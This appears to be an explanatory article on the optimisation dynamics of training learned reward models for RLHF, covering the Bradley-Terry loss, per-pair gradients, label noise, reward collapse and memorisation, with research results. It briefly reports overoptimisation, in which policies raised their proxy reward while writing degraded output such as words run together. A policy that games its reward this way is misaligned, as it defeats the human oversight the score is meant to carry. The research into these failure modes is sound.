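# Optimisation dynamics of training learned reward models

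## What is a learned reward model, and how is it used to oversee another model?

A learned reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like the response. Developers train it on human comparisons of responses, then use its scores to train a second network, the policy, which writes the responses. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that the method suits goals that are hard to specify. For example, most people can pick the more helpful of two answers, even though nobody has a formula for helpfulness.

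RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of training. Developers also reward correct answers directly when a program can check them, as in mathematics or coding. Language models acting as judges now make some of the comparisons that people used to make. Learned reward models remain useful for qualities that no program can check, such as tone and helpfulness. Lambert notes that judge models still tend to score lower than learned reward models on benchmarks built to test reward models.

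### From comparisons to scores

Much of the later work follows the recipe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 that follows instructions. OpenAI first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations, which were answers written by contractors. Contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 preference pairs (two responses to one prompt, labelled with the one the contractor preferred). The contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so a different contractor would have reversed roughly one label in four.

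The reward model starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model. A language model ends in a layer that turns its last internal vector into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Engineers replace that layer with a much smaller one, the scalar head, which outputs a single number. The network takes the prompt and response together as input, and the head's output at the final token is the score.

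That score is meaningful only at the token positions used in training. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) reproduced an earlier OpenAI project on summarising Reddit posts and published the implementation details. They computed the reward model's loss only at the token that marks the end of a response. The head also produced scores at all other tokens, but these were nearly always negative, and they treated them as invalid. A summary without an end token therefore had no valid score, so they gave it a fixed score of −1.

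### The Bradley–Terry loss

People supply an order and the network must supply numbers. The bridge between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assigns each item a positive strength $p$ and sets the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$ at $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. If each strength is $e^r$, where $r$ is the reward model's score, then for a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$,

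$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y^+)}}{e^{r(x,y^+)}+e^{r(x,y^-)}}=\sigma(m),\qquad m=r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-).$$

Here $m$ is the margin and $\sigma(m)=1/(1+e^{-m})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m).$$

Suppose the chosen response scores 1 and the rejected one scores 0. The implied probability that a person prefers the chosen response is $2.718/(2.718+1)$, or 73%, and the loss is 0.31. If the labeller had picked the other response, the implied probability of that choice would have been 27% and the loss 1.31.

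| Margin | Implied chance of the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 5% | 3.05 |
| −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 |

Scores of 101 and 100 imply the same 73% preference as scores of 1 and 0, because the formula contains only the difference. The network could even add a different constant for every prompt without changing the loss, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Scores therefore have no natural zero, so developers choose one. OpenAI shifted InstructGPT's reward model so that the human demonstrations averaged 0. For the same reason, a response that scores 5 on one prompt is not necessarily better than a response that scores 2 on another. The spread of the scores still matters, since doubling them from 1 and 0 to 2 and 0 raises the implied preference from 73% to 88%.

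### How training sets the scores

Everything the reward model has learned sits in its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside the network. The gradient of the loss tells the trainer, for each parameter, how the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Gradient descent moves all of them a short way in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

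Here $\theta$ is the parameters and $\eta$ is the step size, or learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move for a given gradient. Calculating the gradient over every pair before each update would take too much computation, so trainers use a small random batch of pairs. The batch gradient equals the full gradient on average, but each batch differs from it by a random amount called gradient noise. One pass through all the pairs is an epoch. Most trainers use Adam or a close variant, which keeps running averages of each parameter's gradient and squared gradient to give each parameter its own effective step size.

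Huang and colleagues trained on 92,858 pairs for one epoch, in batches of 64, or about 1,450 updates. The step size started at 0.000003 and shrank over the run. On pairs held out from training, models with 1 billion parameters picked the human choice 63% of the time, and those with 6.9 billion did so 69% of the time. High accuracy was hard to reach because the held-out set contained many pairings of summary-writing models that were absent from training, and because people themselves disagree about such pairs. Lambert says trainers usually stop after one epoch because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

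### Training the policy on the scores

The policy also starts as the fine-tuned language model. It samples a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. The algorithm in InstructGPT was proximal policy optimisation, or PPO. In the standard version the reward model is frozen: its parameters stay fixed while the policy trains. The objective is

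$$\max_\pi\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its frozen starting point. The second term is the KL penalty. KL divergence measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the starting model's: sample responses from the policy, take the log of how much more probable each is now than it was at the start, and average. Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.05, so a rise of 20 in that average log ratio cost the policy one point of score.

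The penalty keeps the policy's responses close to the kind that the reward model scores accurately, and preserves some variety in them. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced a way to train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model, gives both reasons for the penalty. Lambert reports that most RLHF implementations still use such a penalty in 2026.

The same objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* takes as its starting point:

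$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt multiplies every term by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. The Bradley–Terry loss leaves this constant undetermined, but that does not affect the optimal policy. The margins between scores do affect it. If two responses were equally likely at the start and score 1 and 0, then with $\beta=0.05$ the optimal policy favours the first by a factor of $e^{20}$, about 485 million to one, although the reward model estimated that 73% of people would prefer it. A real run may not reach that optimum, but the objective pushes the policy towards it equally strongly whether the margin is right or wrong.

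Best-of-$n$ sampling is a simpler way to use the scores. It draws $n$ responses from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing the policy's parameters.

### Proxy reward and gold reward

Researchers need something better than the reward model's own score to tell whether a policy has really improved. Collecting human ratings at every point of many training runs costs too much, so in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human raters. They called its score the gold reward and treated it as the truth. They used a gold model with 6 billion parameters to label 100,000 pairs, trained smaller reward models on 90% of those labels, and optimised policies against the smaller models, whose scores are the proxy rewards. Because the gold model is a network, they could measure both rewards as often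 as they liked.

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) still uses this design, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion trained on up to 300,000 comparisons. Such experiments show how a proxy diverges from the gold model it was trained to imitate, but they cannot show how far the gold model itself is from what people want. In their basic form, they also have cleaner labels than any human dataset, because the response with the higher gold reward is always labelled as preferred.

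### Overfitting and overoptimisation

A reward model overfits when it improves on its training pairs but gets worse on held-out pairs. This can happen before any policy is trained against it. While building InstructGPT, OpenAI first shuffled all the pairs from its rankings into one dataset, so a response from a ranking of nine could appear in eight separate updates, and the reward model overfitted within a single epoch. OpenAI solved the problem by processing all the pairs from one prompt together in a single update.

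Overoptimisation appears only when something optimises against the scores. When this happens, the policy's proxy reward keeps rising while its gold reward falls. For example, two of the policies that Huang and colleagues trained, each with 1 billion parameters, drifted unusually far from their starting model and earned a higher reward than the other runs, even after the KL penalty. But GPT-3.5, which served as the judge in place of people, preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. When the researchers read the output, they found dozens of words run together without spaces.

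According to Lambert, in overfitting the score that looks good and the score that looks bad measure the same task on different data, whereas in overoptimisation they measure different things. A good result on held-out pairs therefore offers limited protection, because those pairs usually resemble the training pairs, while a policy trained to raise its score can produce responses that resemble neither. Lambert considers it an open question which errors in the reward model's training lead to which failures in the policy.

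### Oversight through a score

Optimisation-based oversight means controlling a model's behaviour by training it to maximise a learned score, or by using that score to select among its outputs. It is attractive because it can cover many more outputs than people judge themselves. In the summarisation project, people compared 92,858 pairs of summaries. The policy then trained on a million sampled summaries, which the reward model scored without anyone having to read them.

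The drawback is that the overseer's judgement reaches the policy only through the parameters that the training run produced. The people who compared summaries may have had excellent reasons for their choices, but the policy was trained against the result of about 1,450 gradient updates, made with a particular step size and batch order. Another run could have fitted the same labels equally well but scored new summaries differently, and the policy would then have trained on those scores. Assessing this kind of oversight therefore requires examining the run as well as the labels.

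Three complications make the outcome of a training run hard to predict. First, training is noisy, because some labels do not match the true preference and each batch gives only a rough estimate of the gradient. Second, the loss is non-convex in the network's parameters, so it can have several low points, and where gradient descent ends up depends on where it began and the path it took. Third, the target can be non-stationary. As the policy changes, it produces new kinds of responses, and when developers collect new comparisons of them, as OpenAI did for part of its data, the best parameters for the reward model change.

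## What does a gradient step on one preference pair change?

Each pair in a batch contributes its own gradient to the update, and the size of that contribution follows a short formula. Under this formula, a pair the reward model ranks correctly can change the model more than one it ranks wrongly.

### The gradient for one pair

For a pair with margin $m$, the chain rule splits the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss, $-\log\sigma(m)$, into two factors:

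$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\nabla_\theta m.$$

The first factor, $1-\sigma(m)$, is the prediction error, which is the probability that the reward model assigned to the opposite label. It equals 0.5 when both responses have the same score. It approaches 0 when the chosen response scores far higher than the rejected one, and 1 when the chosen response scores far lower.

The second factor, the gradient of the margin, is easy to calculate for the scalar head. The head computes $r=w\cdot h+b$, where $w$ and $b$ are its own parameters and $h$ is the hidden state, the vector that the network's final layer outputs at the last token. The constant $b$ cancels in the margin, which leaves $m=w\cdot(h^+-h^-)$. The gradient of the margin with respect to $w$ is therefore $h^+-h^-$, and the size of the head's gradient is exactly

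$$\|\nabla_w\mathcal{L}\|=\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h^+-h^-\|,$$

the prediction error times the distance between the two hidden states.

For the rest of the network, known as the backbone, the same product gives only an upper bound. The backbone's parameters $\phi$ affect the margin through the hidden states. If the matrices $J^+$ and $J^-$ describe how each hidden state changes with $\phi$, then

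$$\|\nabla_\phi\mathcal{L}\|=\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|(J^+-J^-)^\top w\|\;\le\;\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|w\|\,L\,\|h^+-h^-\|.$$

The inequality comes from *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026). It relies on the smoothness assumption that $\|J^+-J^-\|$ is at most a constant $L$ times the distance between the hidden states. This assumption could fail for two texts that have similar hidden states but respond differently to a change in the parameters. Xie and colleagues therefore compared the distance with the size of the margin's full gradient. The correlation was 0.93 for Google's gemma-2b-it. For Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 a little later.

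### A worked example

Suppose that only the head trains, with a step size of 0.01. One step on a pair changes $w$ by $\eta(1-\sigma(m))(h^+-h^-)$, so the pair's own margin changes by

$$\Delta m=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\,\|h^+-h^-\|^2.$$

The distance counts twice because a pair that is farther apart has a larger gradient and its margin also changes more for a given change in $w$.

| Pair | Distance | Margin | Prediction error | Gradient norm | Change in margin |
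|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far, ranked wrongly | 10 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 6.2 | +0.62 |
| Near, ranked wrongly | 1 | −0.5 | 0.62 | 0.62 | +0.006 |
| Far, ranked correctly | 10 | +2 | 0.12 | 1.19 | +0.12 |

One step raises the first pair's margin to +0.12, which corrects its ranking. The second pair starts out equally misranked, but one step raises its margin only to −0.494, and correcting its ranking would take about 90 steps. The third pair is already ranked correctly, yet its gradient is almost twice as large as the second pair's.

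A larger step size does not solve this. A step large enough to correct the near pair in one update would raise the first pair's margin by about 50, and steps of that size can make training unstable. Adam does not remove the imbalance either, because it rescales the gradient after it has been summed over the batch, and far pairs still contribute more to that sum than near ones.

### Measurements on real preference data

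To see whether distance has this effect in practice, Xie and colleagues grouped preference pairs with nearly equal prediction error. Within each group, pairs with larger distances had larger gradients.

They then compared the four categories of RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs for testing reward models: Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning. Reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and gradient. A typical Safety pair consists of a refusal and an answer to a harmful request, which have little text in common. By contrast, one of the programming pairs in Reasoning contains two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number. They differ by one letter, which makes the wrong program test whether the original number, rather than its divisor, is prime. The correct program is clearly better, but the plain loss produces only a weak update from such a pair.

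### Reweighting pairs by distance

The remedy that Xie and colleagues propose, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by a weight that falls as the distance grows:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NormBT}}=-\frac{\mu_t}{\|h^+-h^-\|+\epsilon}\,\log\sigma(m),\qquad \mu_{t+1}=0.9\,\mu_t+0.1\,\hat\mu_t.$$

Here $\hat\mu_t$ is the mean distance in the current batch, $\mu_t$ is a running average of those means, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The gradient calculation treats the weight as a constant, because otherwise training could lower the loss just by moving the two hidden states apart.

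The running average is used because the typical distance changes a lot during training. Without it, growing distances would shrink every weight and so reduce the effective step size. When Xie and colleagues removed it, average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 73.6% to 67.8%, below the 72.3% achieved with the plain loss.

In the worked example, a running average of 5.5 would give the far pairs a weight of 0.55 and the near pair a weight of 5.5. The gradients of the two misranked pairs would then both have norm 3.4. Their margins would still change by different amounts, 0.34 for the far pair and 0.034 for the near one, because the change in margin depends on the square of the distance and NormBT divides by the distance only once. NormBT therefore reduces the ratio between the two changes from 100 to 10.

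Xie and colleagues trained two base models for one epoch on each of two datasets. One was a random sample of 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, which combines several open preference datasets. The other was a curated set of 80,000 pairs from Skywork. The table gives the models' accuracy on RewardBench in per cent.

| Base model and data | Reasoning: plain loss | Reasoning: NormBT | Average: plain loss | Average: NormBT |
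|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 75.2 | 77.0 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

Most of the improvement is in Reasoning, as the formula predicts. Where NormBT and the plain loss disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were also concentrated among pairs separated by short distances. However, Llama trained on the Skywork data lost 2.2 points on Chat and 1.1 on Safety. A repeat with five random seeds and 40,000 pairs gave a Reasoning gain of 5.2 ± 2.1 points, so the effect is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run.

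The gains were smaller on some harder tests. On the hardest pairs of RM-Bench, a benchmark built around subtle differences, accuracy rose from 29.5% to 32.5%, still worse than guessing. In best-of-$n$ sampling, NormBT also selected responses that scored higher under a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters. Xie and colleagues trained only small reward models, and they used plain stochastic gradient descent with momentum, so the results do not show how much a developer who uses Adam would gain.

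### When reweighting would amplify label noise

Two responses can have close hidden states because the network hardly represents a decisive difference between them, as with the two prime-factor programs. They can also be near-duplicates, in which case the label is little better than random. The plain loss gives small updates to both kinds of pair, which slows learning from the first kind but also reduces the effect of noisy labels in the second. NormBT raises the weight of both, and Xie and colleagues warn that noisy data and near-duplicates may need careful handling.

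Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mainly on how many of the near pairs have wrong labels. Suppose the reward model gives both responses the same score, so the prediction error is 0.5. A correct label and a wrong label then produce updates of equal size in opposite directions. Over many similar pairs, the net update is 90% of what clean labels would give if 5% of the labels are wrong, but only 20% if 40% are wrong. In the worked example, NormBT multiplies the near pair's influence relative to the far pairs by ten. That would probably help at a 5% error rate but could do harm at 40%, especially if the labels on the far pairs were reliable.

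The data in these experiments suited NormBT. Both datasets consist largely of human-annotated or curated pairs, and Xie and colleagues filtered out pairs whose responses had identical ratings. Ordinary human comparisons may be less suitable. InstructGPT's contractors often disagreed, and if they disagreed mostly about similar answers, NormBT would give the most weight to the least reliable labels. Upweighting similar pairs is safer for code, because a developer can check the labels by running the programs. For other data, it would make sense to collect several labels for a sample of similar pairs before deciding whether to upweight them.

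### How one update changes other scores

An update on one pair also changes the scores of responses outside the batch. Take another response with hidden state $h'$, and again let only the head train. One step changes its score by

$$\Delta r'=\eta\,\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)\;h'\cdot(h^+-h^-).$$

In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) use this formula to explain how preferences generalise. The score rises if $h'$ is better aligned with the chosen response's hidden state than with the rejected one's. The words of the response matter only through $h'$. Language models tend to represent similar meanings with similar hidden states, so an update that favours "Yes, I agree" should also favour its paraphrases.

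Some reward models have no scalar head. *Direct Preference Optimization* showed that any language model $\pi_\theta$ defines an implicit reward through the probabilities it assigns to tokens:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Developers can train this implicit reward model on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but an update affects other responses differently.

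The difference is clearest when every response is a single token. A language model stores a vector $u_y$ for each token $y$ and makes the token's probability proportional to $e^{u_y\cdot h_x}$, where $h_x$ is the hidden state of the prompt. In the difference between two log probabilities, the sum that normalises them cancels:

$$\log\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)=(u_{y^+}-u_{y^-})\cdot h_x.$$

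If the hidden states stay fixed, a step on this pair changes only the vectors of those two tokens. Two tokens that never appear in the training pairs keep their original vectors, so their rewards stay equal throughout training. Razin and colleagues proved that accuracy on such tokens stays at 50%, whereas a model with a score head can rank them correctly if their hidden states separate good and bad responses. The proof assumes fixed hidden states, one-token responses and a sufficiently small step size.

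With longer responses, training can lower the implicit reward of a response that means the same as the chosen one but uses other words. The change in reward is then a sum over pairs of tokens, one from the training response and one from the new response. Pairs of matching tokens get a positive coefficient, but pairs of different tokens that fit the same context often get a negative one, because raising the probability of one token lowers the probability of its alternatives.

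Razin and colleagues tested this with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. They wrote four responses that agreed, which they labelled as chosen, and four that disagreed. They then trained both kinds of reward model from four small language models, this time updating all the parameters. Both kinds ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the models with a score head were still 100% accurate, while the implicit reward models were right only about 2% of the time. Accuracy that far below 50% means the implicit models had learned the reverse preference for the new wording.

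The contrast was less extreme on ordinary data. Razin and colleagues trained six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a dataset of general chat responses, and measured accuracy on three kinds of test:

| Test responses | Score head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75% | 65% |
| Paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

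The implicit models did better on the unfamiliar subjects, which the token analysis does not explain. Score heads also lost accuracy when the wording changed, so the perfect result in the agreement test is partly due to the simplicity of the task. In one example from *reWordBench* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Meta and MIT, a leading 27-billion-parameter reward model with a score head reversed its preference after a few words changed.

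In an experiment by Razin and colleagues, implicit reward models learned to recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. This is evidence against another suggested reason for the weakness of implicit models, that they must learn to write good responses as well as recognise them. The task was to recognise a Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a graph once and returns to the start. Such routes are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models identified correct routes in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly more than the 98.0% for score heads, but could not generate any correct routes.

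### What many updates do to the hidden states

In practice the backbone trains along with the head, so the hidden states change too. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-\sigma(m))\,w$ with respect to $h^+$ and $(1-\sigma(m))\,w$ with respect to $h^-$. Gradient descent therefore tends to move the chosen response's hidden state along $w$ and the rejected response's hidden state in the opposite direction.

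At the start of training this direction is arbitrary, because developers usually initialise the head with random numbers. The first updates can then distort features that the language model learned from far more text than the preference data contains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the original language-model head alongside the new score head. Both heads took the same hidden states as input. They added a text-generation loss to the Bradley–Terry loss, so the hidden states had to remain useful for writing text. In its simplest form, the text-generation loss rewards the network for assigning high probability to the chosen response.

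With 400,000 training pairs and gemma-2b-it, the extra loss raised accuracy on held-out pairs of the same kind only from 72.1% to 73.2%. On HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, accuracy rose from 73.4% to 79.8%. With 40,000 pairs, the gain on that test was larger, from 70.3% to 78.7%. Freezing the backbone gave lower accuracy than ordinary training on all of these tests, so the hidden states need to change, but within limits. Yang and colleagues also trained reward models with 25% of the labels flipped at random, then trained policies on their scores. The gold reward held up better with the extra loss than with the other methods they tried.

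The hidden states keep moving long after the first updates. The prediction error is above zero at any finite margin, so each pass through the data tends to widen the margins. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* that the distance between chosen and rejected hidden states grew during training while the length of the head's vector $w$ stayed close to 1. Since the score is $w\cdot h$, the more extreme scores had to come mainly from the hidden states. The lengths of the hidden states became widely spread and changed on unseen data, and Hong and colleagues regard this spread as the main cause of poor generalisation in reward models.

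Their remedy is to penalise batches whose scores do not add up to zero, which discourages extreme scores. Removing the length of the hidden state from the calculation worked badly in all their tests of generalisation, and they conclude that the length carries useful information. To study the penalty's effect, they estimated the effective rank of the hidden states, which is the number of independent directions they occupy. In a plain reward model with 8 billion parameters, the effective rank was 23 on the training data and 34 on RM-Bench. With the penalty it was about 33.5 on both, which suggests that the network had adapted less narrowly to its training pairs.

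At the strongest setting of the penalty, accuracy on RM-Bench's hard pairs rose from 47.8% to 55.7%, but on easy pairs it fell from 88.4% to 81.9%, and overall accuracy stayed at 70%. Hong and colleagues consider the trade-off worthwhile because earlier work found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts how well a policy trained on the scores will perform. In their own test with a small policy, a milder penalty raised the win rate against a reference model from 8.4% to 9.0% and made the responses much shorter.

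When Xie and colleagues added the same penalty to gemma-2b-it, average accuracy on RewardBench did not change and the Reasoning score fell by a point. The penalty limits extreme scores across the batch, but it does not change how much each pair contributes to an update, so a misranked near pair still produces only a small correction.

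## Why can a reward model get worse with more training on noisy preferences?

Early in training, the reward model mostly learns patterns that many labels share, so its scores for unseen responses also become more accurate. Later steps lower the training loss mainly by fitting individual labels, including wrong ones, and by widening the score gap in pairs the model already ranks correctly, so the model can overfit.

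### Three ways that labels mislead

The simplest kind of label noise is the random flip, where every label has the same chance $\varepsilon$ of being reversed, for example because a labeller clicked the wrong button. If people prefer a response with probability $p$, a share $\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)p$ of the labels will favour it, and a reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss on unlimited data will fit that share. With 20% of labels flipped, a true preference of 95% becomes 77% in the labels, and the fitted reward margin shrinks from 2.9 to 1.2. The margin keeps the correct sign as long as fewer than half the labels are flipped, so with enough data, random flips make the reward model less confident but don't change its ranking.

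Noise concentrated on hard pairs can change which response the reward model ranks higher. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, call this instance-dependent noise, because the chance of error depends on the prompt and response. Suppose a flawed proof looks so convincing that 60% of labellers prefer it to a correct one. A model fitted to these labels will score the flawed proof higher, however many labels the developer collects. This can happen even when only 5% of the labels in the whole dataset are wrong.

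Chance error affects responses that appear in few comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a response whose true reward is 1 point lower than another's still wins 27% of comparisons against it. Over 1,000 comparisons, the observed win rate will be close to 27%, but a single comparison can favour the worse response. Comparing the same responses more times would solve the problem, but most preference datasets label each pair only once.

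The amount of noise in a preference dataset is hard to measure. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a tool that flags labels that contradict a trained classifier's confident predictions. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer and 6.1% in UltraFeedback, but 39% in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness, and 48% in SHP. These are rough estimates, because the classifier can be wrong and a flagged label may correctly record an unusual preference.

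### How one label can produce an unlimited margin

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) uses a small example to show how chance error affects training. Three responses, A, B and C, have true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares A with B 1,000 times and A with C only once. The reward model is a separate adjustable score for each response, with no neural network.

Suppose response A has a true reward of 1, responses B and C have true rewards of 0, and the training data compares A with B 1,000 times and with C once. A should win about 731 of its comparisons with B. The loss on those comparisons is then lowest when A scores $\log(731/269)$, or 1.0, above B, which matches the true gap. This optimum is finite because the labels conflict, so widening the gap improves the fit to some labels and worsens it for others. The single comparison of A and C has no conflicting label,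 so its loss keeps falling as the preferred response's lead grows towards infinity. The label favours A with probability 0.73 and C with probability 0.27. If it favours C, a policy that picks the highest-scoring response would eventually choose C over A, despite C's lower true reward.

Zhu and colleagues prove that for any dataset of more than 500 comparisons, there is a three-response problem in which the fully trained reward model has at least a 9% chance of an expected loss that exceeds the minimum by an arbitrarily large amount. The 9% comes from multiplying a 36% chance that response C appears in exactly one comparison by a 26% chance that this comparison is labelled wrongly.

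Real training stops long before infinity, so what matters is how fast the margin grows. Suppose training uses only the label on A and C, and both scores start equal. Each step raises the winner's score by the step size times the prediction error, and lowers the loser's score by the same amount. If $d$ is the winner's lead and $s$ is the step size multiplied by the number of steps, then for small steps

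$$\frac{\mathrm{d}d}{\mathrm{d}s}=2\big(1-\sigma(d)\big)=\frac{2}{1+e^{d}},\qquad\text{so}\qquad e^{d}+d=1+2s.$$

The table shows the expected loss on this pair, averaged over the labels that other people would give. Its lowest possible value is 0.58, which occurs only when A leads C by exactly 1. The last column weights the two possible labels by their probabilities, 0.73 and 0.27.

| Step size × steps | Margin | Loss if the label is right | Loss if the label is wrong | Average |
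|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.90 | 0.83 | 2.17 | 1.19 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 1.42 | 3.86 | 2.08 |

On average, it is best to stop when the step size times the number of steps is about 0.5, and even then the label has helped only slightly. Training much longer does harm even if the label is right. A margin of 5.28 implies that 99.5% of people prefer A, but the true figure is 73%, so the expected loss is twice that of an untrained model.

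This error could easily go unnoticed in the average held-out loss, even though C would still have the highest score. If the held-out comparisons had the same mix as the training data, a wrong margin of 5.28 would raise the average loss by only about 0.003, because just one comparison in 1,001 is between A and C.

In a neural network, responses share parameters, so labels on similar pairs act somewhat like repeated comparisons of one pair. This lets a reward model learn from data with only one label per pair. But a large network can also fit each label separately, and then every pair in the dataset behaves like the pair A and C.

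### Why margins keep growing

The same problem can affect all the scores at once. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied reward models trained on graded labels, such as "slightly better" and "significantly better". These models learn thresholds that divide the margin between two responses' scores into grades. They proved that once a model places every training pair in the correct grade, multiplying all the scores and thresholds by any number above 1 lowers the loss, so no finite solution is best. The Bradley–Terry loss has the same property, because doubling every score doubles every margin.

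Wrong labels limit the growth of the reward model's scores until the network memorises those labels. Suppose 90% of the training pairs have a margin of 1, and the other 10% have a margin of −1 because their labels are wrong. The loss is then lowest when all the scores are 2.2 times as large. If the network later fits the wrong labels too, every margin becomes positive and the loss no longer limits the scale of the scores.

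Afsharrad and colleagues found large margins on wrong answers in practice. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model with the plain loss, and it misranked 433 pairs on RewardBench by an average of 3.8 points, and some by as much as 20. A model trained with their own method, which used graded labels and a penalty on large thresholds, misranked 282 pairs by an average of 0.5. The penalty could account for part of the drop in margin by shrinking all the scores, but that would not explain the fewer errors.

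### Reward collapse

If a network is flexible enough to fit all its training data (the interpolation regime), training it until it fits every label can also make its scores lose information about how much better one response is than another. Song, Cai and colleagues called this reward collapse in *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023).

Suppose that scores must lie between 0 and 1, and that the data ranks three responses to each prompt. A fully flexible network can fit the scores for each prompt separately, and the Bradley–Terry loss over the three pairs is lowest at scores of 1, 0.5 and 0 for every prompt. The second response to a factual question with one correct answer may be nearly as bad as the third, while all three responses to a request for a poem may be almost equally good. Both prompts still get the same three scores, because the labels contain only the order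 of the responses.

A partly trained network can do better, because it has to use the same parameters for many prompts. If people disagree about small differences in poems, for example, their conflicting labels keep the score margins between those poems small. Training until the network fits every label (interpolation) removes this benefit. Song and colleagues proposed using different losses for different kinds of prompt, so that open-ended and factual questions get different spreads of scores.

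### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how much reward models memorise each preference pair. They trained separate reward models from the same 1-billion-parameter language model on each of 25 random subsets of a dataset. Each pair was in 20 of the subsets. Its memorisation score is the average probability that the 20 models trained on it assigned to its label, minus the average for the other five.

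Verhoeven and colleagues used two datasets. PRISM has about 58,000 pairs, with responses from 21 language models and a rating from 1 to 100 for each response. COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs, and one language model wrote all the responses. They then looked for features of the pairs that predicted memorisation.

In both datasets, the strength of the user's preference predicted the model's performance very well on training pairs but much less well on held-out pairs. The model had therefore memorised many pairs with a clear winner. It would be more useful for the model to judge those pairs by general rules and memorise only subtle or controversial ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the margin on an easy pair is a safe way to lower the loss. The effect of distance that Xie and colleagues measured could also contribute, because responses of very different quality may have hidden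 states that are far apart, so each training step would widen their margin more.

The training method may explain part of the PRISM result, because the loss for that dataset included the strength of the user's preference. The same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the loss did not include it, although Verhoeven and colleagues had to estimate preference strength there from prompts that several users had answered. Individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs, and the analysis shows associations, not necessarily causes. A smaller set of runs with a 3-billion-parameter model gave similar results.

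The reward models also learned incidental patterns from how the data was collected. On PRISM, they favoured the style of certain language models and memorised the cases where users preferred a weaker model's response. On COMMUNITY, they did much worse on held-out pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these users' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment.

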